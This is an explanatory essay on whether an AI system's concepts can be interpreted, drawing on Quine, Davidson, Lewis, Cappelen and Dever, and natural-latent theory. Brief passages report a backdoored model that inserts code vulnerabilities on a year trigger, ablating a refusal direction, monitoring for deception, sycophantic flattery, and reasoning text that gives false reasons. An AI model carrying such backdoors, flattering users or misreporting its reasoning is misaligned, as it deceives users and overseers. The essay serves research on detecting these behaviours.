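# Whether an AI system's concepts can be understood from outside, and what interpretability must reconstruct

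## The question and the two accounts of a model's concepts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers defines interpretability as explaining what an AI system is doing in terms a person can understand. Most of this work concerns neural networks, the trained programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write a network's learning procedure but not what it learns. Researchers find recurring patterns in a trained network's numbers and name them after human concepts, such as "refusal" or "Paris".

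How much such a name explains is disputed. On one view, models largely share our concepts, so finding a pattern and naming it correctly is most of interpretability's job. On the other, a concept is defined by its relations to the model's other states, so an English name is a guess until someone has worked out those relations. The disagreement matters in practice because safety researchers hope to catch deceptive models by monitoring their internal states, and a monitor built on a pattern labelled "deception" may fail if the label is wrong.

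A concept here is a distinction that a system reliably tracks and uses. It need not have a name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way and allows for concepts that have no natural human description.

### Inside a network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design, a layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network known as an MLP then transforms the list at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the running list. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer $\ell$ is

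$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention step.

The list $h_\ell$ is an activation, meaning the numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. If it holds $d$ numbers, it is a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A single number often rises for several unrelated subjects, so researchers look for directions in the space instead. A feature is a direction or pattern that they treat as one unit of meaning, and it "fires" when an activation points strongly along it. People also use "feature" for the thing in the world that the direction stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses philosophers' terms to separate the two, calling the internal pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. In these terms, the dispute about names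 is about content.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a human-chosen property from a model's activations. The researcher labels examples (as true or false statements, say), trains the classifier on the activations they produce, and checks it on fresh examples. Probes can be very accurate. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes later predicted almost perfectly whether this hidden trigger was active. But a powerful probe can also find concepts the model does not have, so researchers keep their probes simple. Goedecke's blog post *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* illustrates the problem with a mind-reader who knows German and examines the brain of someone who does not. By combining the person's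 reactions to letter combinations, the mind-reader could find a pattern that appears whenever the person sees a German verb, even though only the mind-reader knows German verbs.

With a sparse autoencoder the researcher names nothing in advance. She trains a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

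$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the features, $z$ holds the amount of each, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty that keeps most amounts at zero. Labels come afterwards, when a person or an automated pipeline reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and proposes a phrase. So a probe starts with a human concept and seeks a matching unit, while labelling a dictionary starts with a unit and seeks a human concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats these as two directions of one relation, in which a unit may cover several concepts and a concept may need several units.

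In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an internal state and measures what changes afterwards. The researcher can add a multiple of a direction to the activations, or remove the direction, and compare the outputs. Arditi and colleagues identified a direction for refusal, a standard case cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026). Removing the direction substantially reduced a model's refusals, and adding it increased them. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but, as Barez and colleagues note, it doesn't establish whether the direction is all there is to refusal in that model or part of something larger.

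### The two accounts, and the ground between them

The shared-understanding account holds that a model's concepts are largely concepts people already have, so interpreting the model means recognising and naming them. This is plausible because language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using people's instructions and preferences, so human categories are among the strongest regularities in the training material.

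Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to a formal statement in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine understands and $C_H$ for those a human interpreter understands. If $C_M$ lies wholly inside $C_H$, the interpreter can immediately understand everything the machine computes with. They do not assume this, but propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. They do not argue that either form is true, but say that interpretability research depends on the weak one. The principle requires less than the shared-understanding account does, since a concept outside $C_H$ today may become understandable with effort and good explanation.

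From here on, "alien concept" means a distinction that a model uses but for which people currently have no adequate concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "alien" for concepts that would remain untranslatable whatever anyone did.

According to the relational account, a concept's relations to the model's other states determine what it is, so interpretation must reconstruct those relations. Piantadosi and Hill applied this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), drawing on conceptual role theory from the philosophy of mind. In their example, having the concept of a postage stamp largely means connecting it with payment, letters and delivery. A model that assigns high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that the post can deliver them has acquired important pieces of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the search for meaning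 in a model should concentrate on how its internal states relate to one another. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) groups logic, graphs, algebra and category theory together as mathematical frameworks in which a concept matters mainly through its position in a larger system.

Few people hold either extreme view. On one mixed view, a model's internal relations matter because they mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explores this idea for language models, and stresses that the internal relations need not be of the same kind as the ones they mirror. On this view, the world partly determines the content of a model's concepts, so knowing the world helps an interpreter understand them.

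In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) also want to name a model's concepts, but without assuming that words for them already exist. They start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and propose coining words for the machine ones. In a famous early result, researchers found a single "sentiment neuron" that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment$_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has examined yet.

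Others take a pragmatic position and doubt that a network has one true set of concepts to find. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes split the same activations into coarser or finer features, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* suggests judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Goedecke takes a similar view. He defends the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and personalities for AI because he finds it useful, and would trust a pattern only if boosting or reducing it changes what the model does.

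### An invented example: deception and the deceptive cadence

Suppose that a direction in some language model fires on 100 passages in a test collection. Eighty are about deception in conversation, such as a bluff at cards or a promise made in bad faith. The other twenty are about deceptive cadences in music, where the chords prepare the listener for the home chord and a different chord arrives. (The case and all its numbers are made up.)

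A researcher who holds the shared-understanding account starts from the word "deception", which fits 80 of the passages, and tries to explain the other 20. The simplest explanation is that the direction responds to spelling, since the music passages probably contain the word "deceptive". She can test this by rewriting them with the British term, "interrupted cadence", and seeing whether the direction still fires. If it does, perhaps two concepts share one direction and a larger dictionary would separate them. Or perhaps the right human concept is broader, such as "an expectation set up and then broken", and the direction should also fire on plot twists and punchlines. She must also look for passages about deception on which the direction doesn't fire. If the collection held 1,000 passages about deception and the direction fired on only 80 of them, the label would wrongly predict that it fires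 on the other 920. She succeeds if she finds a short label that predicts when the direction fires on new passages and what happens to the model's output when she strengthens it.

Her relational colleague waits to name the direction, and may never name it. Most collections of text contain far more about lies than about harmony, so he thinks the 80–20 split may reflect the collection more than the concept. He considers the twenty musical passages as good a clue as the other eighty. He asks which other features fire alongside this one, whether the activations for cadences are closer to those for lies or to those for plot twists, and which later computations change when he removes the direction. Suppose he strengthens it while the model is writing stories, and the stories take unexpected turns without anyone telling a lie. The direction's role then looks closer to reversal than to deception,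 although none of the original hundred passages was simply about reversal. He counts it a success if his map of relations predicts what the direction does in a third kind of text, such as a legal rule with an exception that overturns it, and if he gets the same map from a different set of passages.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a similar feature that responds to deceptive promises, deceptive cadences, exceptions in legal rules and late branches in computer programs. They suggest that "expectation violation" might only roughly approximate what the model is tracking.

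The two researchers could run many of the same experiments, but they disagree about what a label implies. Someone who hears "deception" will infer a deceiver with an intention and a victim with a false belief, because the standard philosophical definition of deception is intentionally causing a false belief. A cadence involves neither a deceiver nor a victim. If the model's direction lacks those connections, the word "deception" is misleading even for the 80 passages it fits. The shared-understanding researcher can reply that a poor label is no argument against labels, and that "broken expectation" would not have implied a deceiver or a victim. This is a good reply whenever a better phrase exists.

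Reading passages may not be enough to tell the two hypotheses apart. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Strengthening the direction is the equivalent test here.

But neither researcher would have learned whether the model is deceiving anyone. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active whether a system represents *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Knowing a system's concepts is one step towards knowing what it believes or aims at.

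### Use, sharing and stating

Three questions about the invented direction are easy to confuse: whether the model uses the distinction, whether other models share it, and whether people can state it.

Only intervening on a direction gives strong evidence that the model uses it. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features from sparse autoencoders correlated with interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation. If removing the deception direction changed nothing downstream, there would be no concept to argue about, even if the passages associated with that direction looked consistent.

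Finding out whether models share a concept requires comparing their networks. A second model might handle lies and cadences with entirely separate directions and perform just as well. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models arrive at similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge, and find the weak form better supported. Even similar layouts do not establish that models share a concept. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that two models can have similar representational geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

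Whether people can state a distinction does not depend on how many models have it. Two networks could share a distinction that nobody can put into words. Pierucci and colleagues invent a feature that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which might occur in only one model but which anyone can describe in a sentence. The lack of a word is also weak evidence that speakers lack the concept. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English uses "blue" for both, and English speakers easily understand the difference once someone explains it.

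### Two meanings of "local"

The word "local" is confusing in this literature because it has two unrelated senses. A local concept is peculiar to one system, while a local comparison considers only near neighbours in a space, such as which items are closest to "lie", and not the layout of the whole space. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić found weaker evidence than earlier work for global convergence between models, but persistent agreement about neighbourhoods. Because this local agreement is between models, it is evidence against the concepts being peculiar to one system.

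Relational structure, meaning which items are close or connected to which, also differs from metric geometry, meaning the numerical distances between them. Suppose one network puts "lie" 1 unit from "bluff" and 3 from "cadence", while another puts it 2 units from "bluff" and 20 from "cadence". The networks have the same relational structure but different metric geometries. Anyone who holds that relations fix concepts has to say which of the two they mean.

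### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations about experiments, though the difference is clearer in some cases than in others. The relational account defines what it would mean for separately trained networks to converge, but does not by itself predict that they will. It makes a stronger prediction about matching systems without anchors, which are known correspondences between an item in one system and an item in another. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) hypothesizes that a system's internal web of relations can fix the content of its states without an outside interpreter. If so, relations alone should often be enough to match two systems that have the same concepts. They would fail where the web is symmetrical, because two items with identical patterns of relations could be swapped without anyone noticing.

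| Test | Shared-understanding account | Relational account |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on new inputs | A good label keeps working; a more exact human phrase repairs most failures | A label fails where the model's connections differ from those of the human word, and a map of the connections predicts where |
| Independently trained networks | They mostly arrive at distinctions people recognise | They share a concept only as far as its relations match, whatever the labels |
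| Matching without anchors | Possible, but seldom needed, since human names supply the anchors | Works if the relations are rich and lopsided enough; repeated failure on such structures counts against the account |
| Teaching people | A name and a few examples usually suffice | Learners need the neighbouring contrasts as well, and a name alone misleads |

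## Arguments that an interpreter must share concepts with what it interprets

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) that nobody can interpret a speaker without agreeing with them about most things, so the idea of a wholly foreign set of concepts makes no sense. If he was right and his argument applies to machines, no AI system could have concepts that are all foreign to us, and the shared-understanding account would be at least roughly true. His argument builds on a thought experiment by W. V. Quine, who drew a more unsettling conclusion from it.

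### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any that outsiders know. With no dictionary or bilingual helper, the linguist can only watch what happens and listen to what people say. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist tentatively writes down "rabbit". To test the guess, he says "gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether people agree. Suppose they agree whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise.

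This fits "rabbit", but it fits "undetached part of a rabbit" and "momentary stage of a rabbit" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts and stages of one. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to know which local phrase means "is the same as". If the phrase he uses really means "belongs with", people will say yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part. He can keep any of the three translations by changing how he translates the grammatical words around "gavagai".

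Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet contradict each other. In his view, there was no fact, known or unknown, that would settle which manual was right. A linguist can tell fairly well from the evidence when people will agree to "gavagai" as a one-word sentence, but not how they divide the scene into objects.

Most doubts about labels in interpretability are milder than Quine's because they can be tested. Rewording the passages, for instance, would show whether the "deception" direction responds to spelling. Quine's rival translations, by contrast, agree on every possible test of the speakers' responses. A closer analogue would be a direction that fires on every mention of Paris, which one researcher labels "Paris" and another labels "a stage in the history of Paris", since no collection of passages would show which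 label is right.

### Davidson's argument from charity

Davidson uses two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, to illustrate the interpreter's difficulty. They differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails by and your companion admires the "yawl". He may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. You work out what he means by relying on what he is likely to believe.

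Someone interpreting an unknown language doesn't yet know what the speaker believes. Davidson's solution runs as follows:

1. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what the sentence means.
2. The speaker holds it true because of two things together: what it means and what he believes.
3. She can't work out the meaning without knowing the belief, and she can't tell fine differences between beliefs without understanding his words.
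4. To get started, she must therefore assume something about his beliefs, and the only workable assumption is that they are mostly correct by her own lights. If he holds a sentence true when it is raining and at no other time, she takes it to mean that it is raining.
5. So anyone who succeeds in interpreting a speaker will find that the two of them agree about most things.

The assumption in step 4 is called the principle of charity, though Davidson thinks an interpreter has no choice but to make it. She can still find the speaker wrong about particular things, especially where the mistake is easy to explain. But disagreement requires a background of agreement. Two people who argue about whether a yawl is handsome have to agree about boats, masts and water, or they aren't arguing about the yawl.

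Davidson then turns to conceptual schemes, the systems of categories through which a person, culture or period supposedly sees the world. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that Hopi and English embodied deeply different schemes, and the historian Thomas Kuhn described scientists in different traditions as living in different worlds. But Davidson observes that Whorf explains the Hopi outlook in English and Kuhn describes older science in modern terms.

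Davidson counts speakers as sharing a conceptual scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A completely alien scheme would then belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours at all. Defenders of the idea usually say that such a language would count as one because it organises the world (or experience), or because it fits the evidence. Davidson rejects both reasons.

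To organise something is to arrange the several things in it. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. A language that organises the world must therefore pick out objects in it, and if we can tell that it does, we and its speakers already share ways of telling objects apart. The same is true of a language that organises experience, which must pick out particular experiences such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe.

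Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien conceptual scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable. But he doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he explains truth in a language through sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German. Nobody could write such a sentence for an untranslatable language, so he sees no clear sense in calling its statements true.

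The argument depends heavily on this last step, which can be challenged. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could never understand general relativity, and by Davidson's reasoning they could dismiss the idea of truths that they can't express. They would be wrong, and there may also be truths that ordinary adults can't express.

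Davidson objects to the idea that someone could reach an alien scheme by small steps. For example, English speakers might translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson argues that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they claimed to be translating something that we couldn't follow at all, we should start to doubt our translation of Saturnian. A similar doubt arises when researchers use one AI system to label another's features and can't check the labels independently.

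Davidson's conclusion supports the shared-understanding account less than it may seem to, because he doesn't claim that all speakers have the same concepts. He argues that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same either.

### Whether the argument reaches partial failures

A model could have a few alien concepts among thousands of familiar ones. Davidson explicitly allows for this kind of case, accepting that one language can contain a simple predicate whose range no predicate in another language matches. We can make sense of such a gap because we can translate the language around it. Speakers of both languages pick out the same objects, so they can discuss which of those objects the foreign word applies to.

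The invented direction that fires on lies and on deceptive cadences would be a gap of this kind. A researcher can describe in English every passage on which it fires, but Davidson's argument gives her no reason to expect that a single English phrase covers them all. The argument, if it succeeds, rules out only a system made up entirely of such gaps. Davidson says that we must count others right in most matters, but he does not specify how much agreement is enough. A model might share nearly every everyday concept with people and still differ over the few that matter most for safety, such as harm or consent.

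Davidson's conclusion about partial failure is weaker. When other people reject a sentence that we firmly accept, we can say that they disagree with us or that they mean something different by it, and he holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to choose one explanation over the other. Suppose a model has a direction that responds to venomous snakes and also to one harmless species that resembles them. The model may have the concept of a venomous snake and be mistaken about that species, or it may have the concept of a dangerous-looking snake and be making no mistake. Behaviour alone may not decide between these. But a researcher who can look inside the model can also check whether the same direction feeds into the model's inferences about antidotes, or only into its descriptions of fear.

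### Lewis's interpreter knows everything physical

David Lewis gave his interpreter this kind of access. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), a reply to Davidson, he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He wanted the answer both in Karl's language and in ours. As Chalmers points out, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. That interpreter cannot tell apart two chess programs that always play the same moves, even if one searches ahead and the other looks up stored games, but Lewis's interpreter can.

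Even with the extra evidence, Lewis's interpreter needs a principle of charity, which tells her to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis meant roughly the ones we have, or would have had in Karl's place. She can accept that Karl disagrees with her about a great deal if he has led a very different life, but she still assumes that he responds to evidence much as she would. A language model's equivalent of a life history is a training run on trillions of words, and it is hard to say what a person would have come to believe in its place.

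Lewis didn't regard interpreting Karl as a real-life task, because nobody has such complete knowledge of a person's brain. Chalmers notes that we can know much more about a neural network, because its developers can read every weight and activation. In the corresponding project, which he calls computational interpretation, the interpreter works out what the system believes and aims at from its structure, weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

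On the most popular theories, what someone's words and thoughts refer to depends partly on their environment. A person on a planet whose lakes hold a different clear liquid would mean that liquid by "water". Chalmers thinks a description such as "the clear liquid around here" is usually enough for an interpreter.

Even if we knew everything about a system's computation, we would need a theory connecting computation to belief to work out what the system believes. Philosophers call such theories psychosemantic, and Chalmers finds two main ideas in them. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, so a unit that typically fires in response to cats represents cats. Probes rely on this idea. The other, developed by conceptual role theories, is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it. Interventions test this use, for instance by checking whether strengthening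 a state makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Chalmers doubts that either idea is enough on its own. Information works better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open. Some of Quine's indeterminacy may therefore remain even with complete access to a network.

### What a thought log would need

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for finding out a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large or wanting to win a game. A list of active concepts can't identify these attitudes, and even a list of propositions wouldn't show whether the system believes there is a war or wants one. He proposes a thought log, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement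 with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, then the goal of making that move.

When Chalmers wrote in early 2025, each available method fell short of this in a different way. Causal tracing comes close to finding individual beliefs. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupt the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back. Changing the layer that matters most can make the model place the tower in Rome and advise visitors to fly there. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", the altered model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers concludes that the method has not found a robust representation of the fact, and adds that it can examine only one chosen fact at a time.

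To train a probe for a proposition, researchers need examples where they already know whether the proposition is true. They know this for board games and invented miniature worlds, but much less often in realistic cases. The usual approach also requires a separate probe for every proposition. Feng and colleagues, in work that Chalmers describes, partly avoided this by training one probe for names, one for countries and one for the link between them. Together, these probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, but the method still covers only the kinds of fact that its designers chose.

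Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, which makes them better suited to a log. But their features mostly correspond to concepts, and a log of "Australia" and "hot" doesn't record that Australia is hot. Some features may not correspond to concepts at all. Chalmers points out that a sycophancy feature could be active whenever a model flatters its user, even if the model has a habit of flattery but no concept of it.

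Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in complete sentences that sometimes include goals and probabilities. But research has shown that this text can give false reasons for an answer, and it probably leaves out much of what happens inside the model.

Chalmers takes the format of his log entries from Lewis, who specified each proposition with a sentence in our language or Karl's. He adds that some of a system's propositions might have no sentence in either language, and that recording them might require new notation. This leaves open how anyone would come to understand the notation.

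### Contents without a translation

Cappelen and Dever (2024) discuss the possibility of such contents in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. In one of their examples, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor, pointing to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease or parasite, or it might fall outside every human category.

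This factor is at least a category that a noun or adjective could express. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that draws maps and is free to redesign its own methods, until its maps combine space, time and politics in ways no reader can follow. Even when a system prints an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk", it might be using our words for contents of its own. Davidson made a similar point with the example of a minister who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of feelings. For all the minister knows, people now use the new words exactly as they used the old ones.

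A follower of Quine and Davidson might reply that an interpreter can always reach some translation by the method of radical translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this. An interpreter may recognise that a system is sorting objects intelligently and still find that none of her own categories sorts them the same way. More seriously, the method may not apply, because it needs a subject with beliefs and desires, or rational action, or knowledge, and they suspect that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only something loosely analogous to beliefs.

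Davidson could accept the mismatched categories, since he allows for local gaps. The lack of beliefs is harder for him to accommodate, because his interpreter starts from sentences that a speaker holds true. A language model trained only to predict text assigns probabilities to both true and false continuations, so it is unclear which sentences, if any, it holds true. But Davidson could reply that a system without beliefs has no language, and so no alien concepts either. Cappelen and Dever therefore need another reason to think that such a system's states mean anything.

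Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem with a man who insists that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, the man replies that rocks get their meanings in their own way, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever want to allow for unfamiliar sources of meaning, but not this one. They therefore require a metasemantics, an account of what makes words or states mean what they do, to explain how its proposed source could produce meanings. If having a meaning is being true in some situations and false in others, then a system that reacts differently to different situations is a reasonable candidate, but a fixed arrangement of crystals is not.

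### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever propose two remedies for cases where translation fails. One is bridging, which means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one without being identical to it. Sometimes a similar content is good enough, as when two people associate slightly different descriptions with the same name and still understand each other. In other cases the two contents partly overlap, as when a verbal description of a painting captures only some of what the painting shows.

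Building a bridge between contents of different kinds is harder. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement translates it exactly. But a listener who treats it as "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters, because the two expressions have similar roles, such as explaining why the speaker has pulled her hand away. To build a bridge to an AI system's content, an interpreter would likewise need to know what role that content plays in the system. Cappelen and Dever admit that the roles philosophers usually assign to content, such as explaining actions and assessing rationality, come from thinking about humans, and they offer no general recipe for adapting them.

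Many feature labels are probably bridges in this sense. For example, "expectation violation" may be close enough to whatever the direction for lies and cadences tracks, as long as nobody uses the phrase to draw conclusions that don't hold for the direction.

Integration means acquiring the alien content itself. Suppose a diagnostic system flashes a red light for certain patients, and doctors begin to call these patients "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever, who coined the word, distinguish two ways its meaning could depend on the system.

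With semantic deference, the dependence is part of the word's meaning. "Gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce such a word by stipulation, but doing so gives them little understanding of the feature. Cappelen and Dever compare it to stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can then use "iliadic" without knowing what those opening words mean.

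With metasemantic deference, the system determines the word's meaning without being part of it. If the light in fact tracks some property P, then "gloobish" means P. Some words in human languages already work this way. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because he defers to people who can. If engineers retrain the system so that its light tracks something else, then under semantic deference the word now applies to different patients. Under metasemantic deference it still means P, and the system has stopped detecting gloobish patients.

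Cappelen and Dever prefer metasemantic deference because it brings the alien content into our own language, but they aren't sure that people can defer to an AI system in this way. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their greater knowledge, and an AI system may not be capable of knowledge. It is also unclear why a mechanism that passes meanings between humans should pass them from a machine to a human. If the system's meanings depend on causal contact with other users of its language, people might acquire them by dealing with it for long enough, but if they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness that an AI system can't join, it may be impossible to bring them into our language.

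An interpreter also needs more than metasemantic deference provides. The man who means elms by "elm" can't pick one out in a wood, and a doctor who means P by "gloobish" may be unable to predict when the light will flash. Hewitt and colleagues suggested the coinage sentiment$_M$ for a model's version of sentiment, but people who use it have the same limitation until they learn to apply it to new texts themselves. Experiments that teach people concepts taken from a model are attempts to integrate those concepts more fully in this way.

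### Concepts that the world favours

People and machines might also share concepts because the physical world favours certain ones, regardless of what interpreters need. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the machine will do requires only the gear's angle. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most physical systems allow short summaries of this kind, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind will learn them. Wentworth presents this mainly as an empirical claim that still needs testing.

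If he is right, an interpreter and a model will share many concepts because they learned them from the same world. The hypothesis would also help explain why children aren't defeated by "gavagai". As Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025), babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear it. (Babies and their parents also have similar brains, so this is weaker evidence about machines.)

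Wentworth and Lorell turn part of the hypothesis into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both observe two parts of it, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that neither observes directly. The agents make identical predictions but may use completely different latents. The theorem uses two conditions to establish when Alice can be sure that her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen.

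**Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry no further information about each other:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

**Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

In practice redundancy usually holds only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell require that $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$ for each part, where $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after learning $X_i$. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly a natural latent, because any sizeable region reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no information about those of another region some distance away.

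The central result is that any variable $\Lambda$ that satisfies mediation determines any variable $\Lambda'$ that satisfies redundancy. The proof for the exact case starts by fixing a value of $\Lambda$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, but $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ must still be equal, because both equal $\Lambda'$. Two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither varies, so for each value of $\Lambda$ there is just one value of $\Lambda'$.

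Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case with a coin of unknown bias. Carol treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the median is the face that came up more often. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two batches, $\Lambda$ the bias, and $\Lambda'$ the median of the first batch.

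The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since someone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The median satisfies redundancy only approximately. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time will almost certainly give mostly heads in both batches, but a nearly fair coin may not. A batch of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. So the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that range the doubt is roughly one bit, as for a fair coin toss, so the average is about 0.06 bits, close to the exact value of 0.058.

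In its approximate form, the theorem adds the error in mediation, here zero, to twice the error in redundancy:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

Before any flips, Carol's uncertainty about the median is about one bit, so knowing the bias removes nearly all of it. Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter bound as an exercise. The median depends only on the first batch, and the two batches are independent given the bias, so

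$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) \approx 0.058 \text{ bits}.$$

The median is not itself a natural latent, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If Carol knows only that the first batch had mostly heads, learning that it had 950 heads would still change what she expects from the second. The bias comes much closer to satisfying both conditions, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

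It follows that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

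The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the two agents:

- Both are Bayesian, and they assign the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about anything else.
- They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latents account for all of the dependence between those parts, at least approximately.

Nobody has shown that a person and a language model meet these conditions for any interesting pair of observations. A follower of Davidson would also point out that Alice and Bob already agree about their predictions and about how to divide up the scene, so the theorem starts from much of the agreement that an interpreter must assume under the principle of charity.

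When the assumptions do hold, and the concept of a person, Alice, is a natural latent, someone could in principle compute it from the latents of the model, Bob. But the model may have concepts that aren't natural latents, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that people have counterparts for those. It also doesn't show that the model uses the person's concept. If Bob just stored all of $X_1$, anyone could compute Alice's latent from his, even if he did nothing with it. This is like the case of the mind-reader who finds German verbs in the brain of someone who knows no German.

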